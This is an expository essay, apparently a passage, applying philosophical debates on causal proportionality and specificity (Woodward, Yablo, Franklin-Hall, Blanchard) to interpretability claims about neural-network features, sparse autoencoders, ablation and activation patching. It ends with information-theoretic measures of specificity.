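# Proportionality and Specificity in Causal Claims About Neural Networks

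## What a causal claim about a neural network says, and how it can be the wrong size

Interpretability research studies how artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models and image classifiers, work internally. Its findings are usually short claims about parts of a network, such as that one unit represents a concept or that a group of components performs a task. These claims are explicitly or implicitly causal because they concern what activates a part or what the part brings about. Such a claim can be true and still be the wrong size, covering too many cases or too few. Philosophers of causation have debated this kind of fault since the early 1990s, though mostly not in relation to computers.

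A unit in a language model might activate on the word "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would be too broad for this unit because it also covers "bus stop", where the unit does not activate. The label "stop after don't" would be too narrow, since the unit also activates on "won't stop".

| Text | Does the unit fire? | Does "the word stop" cover it? | Does "stop after don't" cover it? |
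|---|---|---|---|
| don't stop | yes | yes | yes |
| won't stop | yes | yes | no |
| bus stop | no | yes | no |

The case comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a label for every neuron of the older model GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). They credit their colleague Leo Gao with finding the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the labels were too broad. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues gave the triggers as "don't stop" and "can't stop". EleutherAI, an open-source research group, changed "can't" to "won't" when it retold the example and set the two bad labels side by side. The discrepancy is small, but a label of the right size would have to settle it. Both groups treat the problem as one of classification, in which a label sorts texts well or badly, and neither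 connects it with the philosophy of causation.

### The parts that the claims are about

A feature is a unit of a network's internal activity that someone takes to represent something. It may be a single neuron or a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers also use the word for what is represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the unit the vehicle of the representation and what it represents the content. Using "feature" only for the vehicle is safest, because a claim about size compares the vehicle with the content, and that comparison is hard to state if one word means both.

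Single neurons tend to make poor features. As Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network can hold more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling these apart. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active features out of a large learned set. If x is the model's activity at some layer, the SAE computes

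z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), and then x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec,

where the W's and b's are learned numbers and σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is one feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the few entries that remain. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using a σ that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training rewards a good reconstruction from few features. It does not reward a match with any human concept, so the labels come afterwards, from people or from other models. Gao and colleagues also warn that as SAEs grow and their features become more specific, the "stop" kind of error gets worse.

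A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think produces one behaviour. Millière and Buckner describe the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and a circuit as a piece of that graph. Their standard example involves induction heads, components that continue a pattern found earlier in the text. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head matches the second "cat" to the first, retrieves the word that followed the first, and raises the probability of "sat".

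Most experiments use one of two operations, ablation or interchange intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. To ablate an SAE feature, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set only that feature's entry of z to zero, which amounts to subtracting the feature's share from the model's activity. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a component's value with the value it had on a different input. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal values, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the Germany run with one component set to its France value. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information that the answer depends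 on.

### What it takes to be a cause

Millière and Buckner take their idea of a cause from interventionism, a view that the philosopher James Woodward developed. Its minimal condition is that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. They add that for X to be a direct cause, the intervention must change Y while all other variables stay fixed.

An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the other causes of the effect as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical" and uses a barometer to show why this matters. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer's reading and whether a storm occurs, so the reading is correlated with storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one. A less surgical change can mislead. If a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect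 to, giving the drug has affected their recovery through their expectations and not through the drug itself.

An intervention on a network can also affect the output by a route other than the one being tested. SAEs rebuild a model's activity imperfectly, so a researcher who replaces the original activity with a reconstruction missing one feature has both removed the feature and introduced reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the reconstruction without the feature to the full reconstruction, never to the original activity. The paper discusses confounding rather than surgical interventions, but the drug example calls for the same precaution.

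Even a clean intervention establishes little by itself. Woodward's *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021) retells Stephen Yablo's 1992 story of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. By the minimal condition, the scarlet colour caused the peck, because the condition requires only one swap that makes a difference, and Sophie stops pecking when a green target replaces the scarlet one. But she would still peck at a crimson target. "The red colour caused the peck" is therefore the better claim, because it covers all the red targets. The claim that Sophie pecked because the target had some colour or other is too broad, since it wrongly implies that she would also peck at a green one.

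"Scarlet" is too narrow, like "stop after don't", and "some colour" is too broad, like "the word stop". The text corresponds to the target, and the unit's firing corresponds to the peck, though neither Woodward nor EleutherAI draws this parallel. Philosophers call the standard proportionality, which requires a stated cause to include what makes a difference to the effect and leave out what does not. Yablo held that the scarlet claim is false, while Woodward counts it as true but less good, and this dispute has its own literature.

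Features meet the minimal condition especially easily, because an experimenter can turn a feature up as far as they like. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in Google's Gemma-2 that fires on the word "primary". They increased its activity while the model continued the sentence "She saw a". At a low setting, nothing relevant happened. At a medium setting, the model wrote about a teacher, which they count as no effect, though it looks rather like a drift towards schools. At a high setting, it wrote "school" over and over. The feature is therefore a cause of what the model writes, since some intervention on it changes the output, but this shows very little about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

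A true causal claim can have shortcomings other than being the wrong size. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) discusses proportionality alongside stability and specificity. Stability is the degree to which a causal relation holds when background conditions change. Specificity concerns, among other things, causes that could be cited for almost any effect. For example, removing a component that a network needs for every task will impair its performance on the task under study along with all the others.

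### What makes a feature fire, and what its firing does

The sentence "this feature represents C" contains two causal claims: that C in the input makes the feature fire, and that the feature's firing pushes the output in a direction related to C. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that what a feature represents depends on both its causes and its effects, and gives an example in which they differ. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but turning it up promotes the concept of war. The feature seems to serve phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both findings. The label "business competition" leaves out the feature's effect, while "war", read as a description of when the feature fires, would miss most of the sentences that activate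 it.

Liu and Deng point out that each SAE feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights read from the model's activity and determine whether the feature fires, and the decoder weights write back into that activity. A person may be able to interpret one set but not the other.

A description of a neuron can be the right size for what makes it fire without specifying what its firing does. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The label "full stops" would fit equally well whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

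An explanation can also be too broad about a feature's effects. EleutherAI found a feature that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks with no evident pattern, but most strongly promotes "her", "she", "herself" and similar words. The group gives the true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". All ten promoted tokens it lists are feminine, so "feminine pronouns" would fit that evidence better.

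Arad and colleagues measured how often what activates a feature differs from what the feature does to the output. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma-2, 6,800 in all, and listed the 20 vocabulary items that each feature's decoder weights most favour. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much turning the feature up raises the probability of a listed token, with an allowance for rank. Features rarely scored high on both. Early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero, and late layers had the opposite. The "primary" feature scored 0.82 for input and almost nothing for output. A later feature, whose decoder favours "hair", scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output, and turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

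Both scores depend on the list of 20 words, so a feature whose role doesn't involve particular words will score low on both. Many features in the middle layers did, but this isn't evidence that they do nothing. Liu and Deng describe features that influence where the next layer gets information and don't correspond to any recognisable word on either side.

A feature's effects may also lack a single description. Hoang and colleagues distinguish what a feature detects, whether it has a causal effect, and how that effect varies across contexts. A feature tied to Paris might be expected to have much the same effect in a question about capitals as in a comparison of tourist destinations, but the effect of a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word depends on which word is there to copy. When the researchers removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in output, few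 features showed one consistent direction of effect. Any description of a copying feature that names a particular output word will be too narrow, even if it fits the first few examples. It would be more accurate to describe the feature by the copying operation.

### Observing and intervening

Researchers observe a feature by running texts through the model, recording when the feature fires, and comparing the record with the label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test what information a neuron encodes by checking whether it fires on all and only the inputs that the label picks out. The label is too broad if the neuron doesn't fire on some of those inputs, and too narrow if it also fires on others. To test whether the model uses the information, they give it prompts of the form "The year after Y is", replace a neuron's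 value with the one it takes for a different input, and see whether the answer changes to match that input.

Being able to read information from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but it would not follow that the pond does anything with the word. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about refusal, when a model declines a request. If activity at some layer predicts refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is readable there. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested, but may not yet call the activity "the" refusal mechanism. They add that even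 if a feature's label predicts when the feature fires on new text, this does not establish what the feature does.

Interventions can test what makes a feature fire, as well as what effects it has, if they change the text. EleutherAI looked for features that respond to a word regardless of context by placing the word among 19 random tokens and checking whether the feature still fired. The "stop" feature should fail such a test. Ablating the feature would not show what triggers it. Liu and Deng say that their own method, setting a feature to zero, tests what the feature writes and is the wrong test for what it reads.

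Even when a claim is about a feature's effect on the model's output, an ablation may not settle how broad the claim should be. Liu and Deng took features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of words, ablated each one, and measured the change in the model's score for the word most closely tied to it. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than for a comparison feature of matched strength. This is good evidence that the features affect those words. But measuring one word per feature doesn't show how many other words are also affected, so it can't distinguish a label of the right breadth from one that is too narrow.

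Sophie's trainer would be in the same position with only a scarlet target and a green one. Swapping them would show that colour matters, but not whether Sophie responds only to scarlet or to red in general. The trainer would need a crimson target to find that out. For claims about features and circuits, the question is therefore what observational and interventional tests can each show about whether the claim is the right size.

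## The philosophical argument over proportionality

Yablo uses the story of Sophie the pigeon in an argument about the mind. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the second half of a survey of the debate, gives the example of a monkey that intends to reach and does so. Some pattern of neural activity underlies the intention and seems enough to produce the movement, which makes the intention look unnecessary. One reply is that the exact neural pattern is too detailed to be the cause, just as scarlet is too detailed to be the cause of Sophie's peck. Yablo's definition provides the test for "too detailed" that this reply needs.

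Philosophers call red a determinable of scarlet, because scarlet is one specific way of being red, and they call scarlet a determinate of red. As Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, sets out the definition, a property C is proportional to an effect E when two things are true:

- For any determinable of C, had the determinable been present without C, E would not have occurred. (C is required.)
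- For any determinate of C, had C been present without that determinate, E would still have occurred. (C is enough.)

The target had to be red for Sophie to peck at it, and being red was enough. It did not need to be scarlet, because she would have pecked at a red target of another shade, such as crimson. Having some colour or other was not enough, since she would have ignored a target that was not red, such as a green one.

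Yablo was judging only this case when he called the scarlet claim false. Some later philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, required every true causal claim to be proportional. Critics often attribute that view to Yablo too. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, the other half of the survey, calls this a mistake and quotes Yablo's milder advice that "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred". Some of the best-known objections work only against the stricter view.

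### Two counterexamples to Woodward's first version

Yablo's definition compares properties that are either present or absent. Many causes are quantities, such as a weight or the strength of a feature's activity, and Woodward wanted a standard that covers them too. He therefore wrote his version in terms of variables, which are anything that can take different values. Sophie's behaviour is a variable with the values "peck" and "no peck", and the claim that red causes pecking adds a variable with the values "red" and "not red".

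Woodward's 2010 version of proportionality, (P), is an ideal that causal claims can approach more or less closely. A claim meets the ideal if (a) it gives accurate information about when the effect would take each of its values, and (b) it gives no other information. Clause (b) is meant to exclude distinctions between values of the cause that make no difference to the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, reads (P) as requiring a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect.

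Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, explains how (P) favours red. If the cause variable has the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet", the claim violates (a), because it implies that a crimson target would have prevented the peck. If the variable has a separate value for every shade, the claim violates (b), because Sophie treats scarlet and crimson alike. With the values "red" and "not red", the claim satisfies both clauses.

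Franklin-Hall found a variable that satisfies (P) but has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so the claim is accurate and every change in the cause changes the effect. It is still a worse explanation than "red", since it leaves open what Sophie would do with crimson, green or any other colour. The same construction works for any event that depends on anything at all. Someone can describe the actual cause in as much detail as they like and pair it with one equally detailed alternative under which the event would not have happened. So (P) gives no reason to prefer a general description to a detailed one.

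An interchange intervention that only swaps a prompt about France with one about Germany uses a variable of this kind, though Franklin-Hall does not discuss neural networks. The result may be accurate for both prompts, but it would not show whether the component handles only these two countries, countries in general, or all proper names.

In 2012, the philosophers Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober published a different counterexample, which Woodward retells, to the idea that a proportional claim mentions no more than is needed for the effect. Suppose Y depends on X along a curve that bends back, so that X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6, and X is in fact 3. X did not need to be 3, because X = 22 would also have given Y = 6. Yet it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6.

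Woodward accepts this and thinks it is also a problem for clause (b). Moving X from 3 to 22 changes the cause but not the effect, so (P) counts against the claim. (P) would count against any cause whose curve bends this way, though there is nothing wrong with such causes.

### Woodward's replacement

Woodward's new version, (P*), starts from two defects a causal claim can have. It can imply a dependence that does not exist, which he calls falsity, or leave out one that does, which he calls omission. (P*) compares claims about the same effect, all of which meet the minimal condition for causation. Other things being equal, the better claim represents more of the dependence that exists and implies none that does not.

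Under (P*), the scarlet/cyan claim is worse than the red one because of what it omits. Shapiro and Sober's case is not a counterexample to (P*), because the curve gives the value of Y for every value of X, and (P*) allows two values of the cause to produce the same value of the effect.

Three terms from *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* make the change easy to see. A claim is exhaustive if it covers the whole relevant range of cases, accurate if it is right about the cases it covers, and parsimonious if different values of the cause always go with different values of the effect. The survey applies them to a platform that collapses under more than 1,000 kg. The same terms give the following results for Sophie.

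| Values of the cause variable | Exhaustive? | Accurate? | Parsimonious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, not red | yes | yes | yes |
| scarlet, not scarlet | yes | no | yes |
| scarlet, cyan | no | yes | yes |
| every shade separately | yes | yes | no |

(P) requires accuracy and parsimony, while (P*) requires accuracy and exhaustiveness. The scarlet/cyan variable therefore passes (P) but does badly on (P*), and the variable with every shade does the opposite.

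Woodward denies that a causal claim must be proportional to be true. One of his reasons is that omission is a matter of degree, since a claim can omit one shade of red or a hundred, while truth is not. On The Brains Blog, he says that the ordinary requirements on causal claims already exclude falsity, and that proportionality adds a requirement against omission. On this view, a claim that cites "some colour or other" as the cause is false, while one that cites "scarlet" omits other shades of red. In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), Woodward calls better proportionality a defeasible reason for preferring a claim, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh.

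Whether the scarlet claim is true depends partly on the theory of causation behind it. The claim meets Woodward's minimal condition, but he also considers a stricter one, which requires every intervention that makes a given change in the cause to have the same result. The claim fails the stricter condition if its values are "scarlet" and "not scarlet", because a target that is not scarlet may be blue or crimson. Woodward thinks neither condition is uniquely correct. He also points out that the scarlet/cyan claim meets both, so a stricter theory of causation would still need a separate standard of proportionality.

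Woodward does not discuss labels, but the same distinction between falsity and omission applies to the two bad labels for the "don't stop" neuron. "The word stop" is false, while "stop after don't" leaves out other cases in which the neuron fires. The second label would also be false if someone read it to mean that the neuron fires nowhere else.

The word "exhibits" in (P*) also means that, for Woodward, an explanation has to display the dependence, so that someone who has the explanation can work out what would change the effect. His example is Richard Feynman, who had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave but said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. The theory presumably implied an answer, but that was not enough to explain superconductivity. A complete list of a network's weights seems to have the same limitation. It determines the network's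 output for every input, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about what the output depends on.

### A coarse description is allowed, not required

One could explain the peck by giving the exact shade and a rule that assigns "peck" to every shade of red and "no peck" to every other colour. This explanation captures the same dependence as "red", so the two rank equally under (P*). For Woodward, proportionality therefore permits using a coarse variable but does not require it.

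The permission depends on a fact about the world, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Once an experimenter has fixed whether the target is red, further changes of shade make no difference to pecking. Similarly, once the temperature and other large-scale properties of a gas are fixed, the positions of its molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour. Such a coarse variable may not exist. If every detail matters to the effect, any short description will omit something relevant.

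In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock compares coarse and fine descriptions of a cause. Suppose a picture hook holds up to 20 pounds, and a 32-pound picture hung on it falls. On the usual view of proportionality, the cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. But an explanation that gives the exact weight and a rule for when pictures fall satisfies Woodward's condition perfectly. Hitchcock thinks philosophers have overlooked this kind of explanation because they expect the single phrase that names the cause to cover both what happened and how the effect depends on it.

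Woodward grants all this in his reply to Hitchcock and maintains only that proportionality determines when we may stop adding detail. This is a retreat from the original project of showing that "red" is better than a more detailed alternative. *Part I* remarks that without the parsimony requirement there seems to be no preference for generality left, since even the most specific cause can figure in an exhaustive and accurate model. Blanchard is not convinced that the case of 3 and 22 justifies the retreat, and would still rank "red" above the list of every shade, but does not argue the point.

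The retreat matters less than it might seem for labels of features, because nobody can write down a rule that covers every text. In practice, the choice is between short descriptions that all leave something out. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo raise a difficulty closer to this situation. They propose that people use lossy compression when they represent causes, giving up some information about what the effect depends on in return for a simpler picture. Woodward's account implies that people should not do this, although he also treats their actual reasoning as evidence about how they ought to reason. A three-word label for a feature is likely to be lossy in this sense, and (P*) doesn't specify how much omission a gain in simplicity can justify.

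### The lumping objection

The scarlet/cyan variable covers too few cases, so an obvious repair is to require that the values of the cause cover all of them. Franklin-Hall thinks this requirement favors variables that are too broad. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. Consider a variable with two values, "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". It covers more of the ways a peck can come about than "red" does, so the repaired standard should rank it higher. Yet it is a poor explanation, because we learn little from it about what happened.

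In Franklin-Hall's more realistic case, the number of rabbits falls after the number of foxes rises. An ecologist would cite the foxes, but the repaired standard favours a single factor made up of foxes, floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse the warrens. In her view, adding a stability requirement does not help, because the required background conditions can also be built into the variable. For example, "red target" becomes "red target in good light", and each item on the list can be expanded in this way until no change in the background could disturb the relation.

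Labels for neurons have a version of this problem. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A label that joined them all with "or" could cover exactly the cases in which the neuron fires and still be unsatisfying. Whether it is unsatisfying for the same reason as the pigeon's list depends on what is wrong with that list.

Woodward's diagnosis relies on the difference between a variable and its values. The values of one variable exclude one another, as a cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 kg and 20 kg, whereas the values of separate variables can occur in any combination. An experimenter can tickle Sophie while showing her a red target, a green target or none, so colour and tickling are separate variables and should have separate arrows leading to the peck. A blindfold would remove the arrow from colour but not the one from tickling. The lumped variable has only one arrow,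 so it cannot represent this. Because it omits part of the dependence, it ranks below the version with separate variables under (P*) itself.

Franklin-Hall anticipated this kind of answer. She argues that if explanations may cite a whole network of variables, a network that uses scarlet and cyan will do as well as one that uses red, and the most detailed network will do best because it also describes the mechanisms inside each arrow. Woodward's distinction seems to deal with the scarlet/cyan network. A single target can't be both scarlet and crimson, so the two belong to one variable, and a variable that lacks crimson omits something. For the most detailed network, Woodward answers that the standard ranks only explanations that someone can actually produce. This answer is less secure for neural networks than for pigeons, because researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural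 network.

Blanchard instead starts from the purpose of explaining a single event, which for an interventionist is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red rather than not red" contains all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan", and more. The lumped explanation gains some information relative to "red" but also loses some. It implies that Sophie would not have pecked if someone had removed the red target and also ensured that nobody fed or tickled her. It does not imply that changing the colour alone would have been enough, because it leaves open whether a tickle would have made her peck anyway.

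Blanchard therefore restates the requirement that an explanation cover more cases. Covering more alternatives to the actual cause, such as other colours of the same target, makes an explanation better, but covering independent circumstances, such as tickling, does not. This version of proportionality makes "red" a better explanation than "scarlet" but does not rank "red" against the list.

The list violates a further principle, which Blanchard calls Specificity. Mentioning tickling and food suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck, but no one was tickling Sophie, so this would have changed nothing. Blanchard's principle is unrelated to the kind of specificity that concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. A moderately general explanation is best because it covers all the colours that matter while still identifying what someone would have had to change.

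Blanchard's argument applies only to single events. For the general question of why pigeons peck, Blanchard finds a list of all the ways it can happen perfectly appropriate. The argument would therefore help with questions about one output, such as "why did the model produce this word here?". Most claims about features and circuits are general, and Woodward's argument would help with those, for example "what makes this neuron fire?". Woodward's reply suggests that a label joined with "or" can acceptably list separate causes, but is misleading when used as the name of a single cause. It also suggests blocking one route to the neuron to test whether the others still work.

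McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends (P) as it stands by restricting the variables it applies to. A variable's values must be exhaustive, so that it always takes at least one of them, and exclusive, so that it never takes more than one. Both requirements are relative to a background set of possibilities. If a paint chip could be any colour, Franklin-Hall's variable is ruled out because scarlet and cyan are not exhaustive. Near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, the same variable is exhaustive and the scarlet claim is acceptable.

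Unlike Woodward, McDonald holds that a cause must be proportional to its effect. One objection is that this requirement makes ordinary causal claims false. Socrates drank hemlock and died, but he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves, so "drinking hemlock" looks too narrow to be the cause. McDonald replies that people don't normally have eating hemlock in mind as a possibility. If Socrates could have done both, drinking and eating are separate variables, and with eating held fixed at "no", whether he dies depends on whether he drinks. If his jailer could afford leaves or a drink but not both, the cause is that Socrates consumed hemlock, and McDonald thinks common sense would agree.

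These requirements alone do not exclude the lumped variable, because its values, "at least one of these" and "none of these", are exhaustive and exclusive. McDonald excludes it by further assuming that a variable stands for one type of property of one thing, but this leaves open what counts as one type. Working relative to a set of possibilities is still useful. For a feature, the set would be the range of texts under consideration, so a label could be the right size for English prose but too broad for computer code.

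### Which objections survive

(P*) handles the scarlet/cyan case and the case of 3 and 22. The lumping objection remains, though it is weaker than it was. Woodward's reply works when the listed causes can vary independently and act by separate routes, but he gives no general account of when variables are separate. Blanchard has to explain why "a red target" is not itself a lump, since the target might have been a red tile or a red shirt. He answers that the phrase refers to the particular object Sophie saw. That answer does not work for a general claim about what makes a neuron fire, because such a claim refers to no particular text. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* objects that Blanchard's criterion, without some addition, threatens to treat many ordinary causes as lists.

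Some philosophers supply the ingredient by requiring that causes be natural properties, ones that mark real divisions in the world. Others find this requirement mysterious, and it may give the wrong results. Suppose Sophie pecks at red things and yellow things, and physicists discover that all of these things share some microscopic structure that her eyes do not detect. "Red or yellow" would then be a fairly natural property, but it would explain her pecking no better than before.

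A description can also be too general without listing alternatives. If Lucy destroys a sandcastle by dropping a rock on it, "Some object with enough momentum struck it" covers more cases than "Lucy dropped that rock" but seems, if anything, a worse explanation. The example has no separate variables to distinguish, so it is hard to see how Woodward's reply would help.

A causal claim can include irrelevant detail without anyone noticing if that detail always accompanies the real cause. The survey's example is "a red target together with the existence of black holes". Black holes exist in every situation worth considering, so this combination correlates with pecking exactly as well as the red target does. Similarly, a coin's value correlates with the sound it makes on the floor, because coins of different values differ in size and shape. Observation alone could not separate the value from the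 sound, but an intervention could, since a government could revalue the coin without changing the metal. The same should hold for two properties of text that always occur together in the examples used to label a feature.

Redundancy is a harder problem. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and if she had not thrown, Billy would have. Her throw caused the break, but the window breaks whether she throws or not, so the value of the effect does not vary with the value of the cause. A network in which one component takes over when another is missing would raise the same difficulty for any claim based on ablation. Holding Billy's behaviour fixed helps here, but it requires deciding which other causes to hold fixed, and it does not help when both of them throw.

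### Relative to which effect?

(P*) ranks claims only after someone has chosen the effect. Woodward grants that this choice reflects the investigator's interests, and thinks no theory of explanation can avoid this. Hitchcock's example of a picture shows why the choice matters. Whether the picture falls depends only on whether it weighs more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock also wants to know whether he can lift it, which Woodward supposes might depend on whether it weighs more than 50 pounds. The cost of shipping may depend on the exact weight. Hitchcock would rather use one weight variable for all these effects than a separate variable for each, and Woodward agrees that considering several effects together can be a reason to use finer descriptions.

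In some sciences, a single level of description works for a whole group of variables. Temperature, pressure and volume, for example, are at the right grain for explaining one another. Woodward suggests that standards like proportionality should perhaps apply to groups of variables rather than to one cause and one effect at a time.

Claims about features involve the same choice of effect, though papers do not always state it. A two-valued description, such as "red" or "not red", is the right kind of answer if the effect is whether a feature fires, but it will omit most of the dependence if the effect is how strongly the feature fires or how much it raises the probability of each possible next word.

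## Specificity and its measures

Biologists often call a cause specific to its effect, and interpretability researchers apply the same word to features, circuits and labels. The word has at least four meanings. In one, it is a criticism. Another is so close to proportionality that philosophers have proposed the same formula for both.

### One word, several standards

The usual philosophical example is transcription, in which a cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA with the help of an enzyme called RNA polymerase. The DNA and the polymerase are both causes of the RNA, since changing either one can change what the cell makes. But as Bourrat (2018) explains in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, altering the DNA changes the sequence of the RNA with some precision, while altering most other ingredients only determines whether the cell makes that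 RNA. The DNA has fine control, meaning that many different settings of the cause produce many different states of the effect.

Specificity can also mean a one-to-one relation, in which each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, and vice versa. Immunologists use the word this way when they call an antibody specific. *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) describes an antibody that interacts with only one type of antigen, the molecule it recognises, where that antigen interacts with no other type of antibody.

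A causal relationship can have one-to-one specificity without giving fine control. An ordinary light switch is one-to-one, because "up" always goes with "on" and "down" with "off", but it offers only two outcomes. A dimmer with ten levels of brightness is one-to-one and also gives fine control. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes a dial with ten positions, five that turn a bulb on and five that turn it off. The dial isn't one-to-one, and it controls the bulb no more finely than the switch does.

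When interpretability researchers call a circuit specific, they often mean that it affects its own task much more than other tasks. "Selectivity" is a better word for this. The closest example in the philosophical literature is a gene that affects an organism's colour but not its size, which Gebharter and Eronen give as a case of one-to-one specificity. The example matches whole variables, such as a gene and a trait, rather than their values. Selectivity is a weaker condition than one-to-one matching, because a task may depend on several components that each affect nothing else. It also doesn't require fine control, since a component that could only switch one task on or off would be perfectly selective. Conversely, a component that determined which name the model wrote in every task would have fine control but no selectivity.

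A label can also be "overly specific", meaning too narrow. The label "stop after don't" is overly specific for a neuron that also fires on "won't stop". Someone who reads that a feature is "highly specific" therefore needs more context to tell whether it has a large range of effects, a single effect, or a very small set of triggers.

### Measuring information under intervention

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed to measure fine control with information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, usually in bits. If Y takes each of its values y with probability p(y), its entropy is

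H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Bourrat explains this as the number of yes-or-no questions that someone should expect to need to find out the value. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two tosses have 2 bits. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows the value of X. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty:

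I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

A barometer's reading carries information about storms in this sense without causing them. To exclude such cases, Griffiths and colleagues calculate the information with X set by intervention, as if an experimenter assigned its values at random. If the barometer's needle were set at random, its position would carry no information about storms. In what follows, X is always set by intervention.

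DNA doesn't always score higher than the polymerase on this measure. In a simple model that Bourrat takes from Griffiths and colleagues, there are four equally likely DNA sequences, and the polymerase is active half the time. An active polymerase turns each sequence into its own RNA, and an inactive one produces nothing. The DNA and the polymerase then each carry 1 bit of information about the RNA. The DNA carries more only if there are more than four sequences. With 16, for example, it carries 2 bits, while the polymerase still carries 1.

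How specific a cause is depends on which of its values count as possible and how often each occurs. Griffiths and colleagues argue that specificity isn't well defined without these probabilities. Bourrat reports three proposals for choosing them: actual frequencies, biologically normal frequencies, or equal frequencies for all values, which suit an interest in what a cause could do. Griffiths and colleagues had raised difficulties for the project of singling out genetic causes as more specific than other cellular mechanisms. Weber (2017) defends the project against these difficulties in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*

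### Three ratios

Gebharter and Eronen divide the information by three different entropies, which gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- I(Y;X) / H(Y) is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes. They read this as the cause's power, influence or control over the effect.
- I(Y;X) / H(X) is the share of the variation in the cause that shows up in the effect.
- I(Y;X) / H(X,Y) compares the information with the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the cause and the effect taken together. They read this as proportionality.

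The joint entropy is the sum of H(Y|X), H(X|Y) and the information that X and Y share. The proportionality score therefore reaches 1 only when H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) are both zero. Gebharter and Eronen match these two conditional entropies to the two clauses of Woodward's first definition, (P). If H(Y|X) is zero, the cause gives complete information about when the effect takes each of its values, as clause (a) requires. If H(X|Y) is zero, every difference between values of the cause makes a difference to the effect, as clause (b) requires.

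Bourrat had already used the same quantity for one-to-one specificity. His measure divides the sum of the two leftover entropies by the joint entropy, so it equals 1 minus the proportionality score. The two standards share a measure because clause (b) asks for a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. The two papers use "specificity of the cause" for opposite things, however. Gebharter and Eronen use it for the control ratio, while Bourrat uses it for the property that the ratio with H(X) captures.

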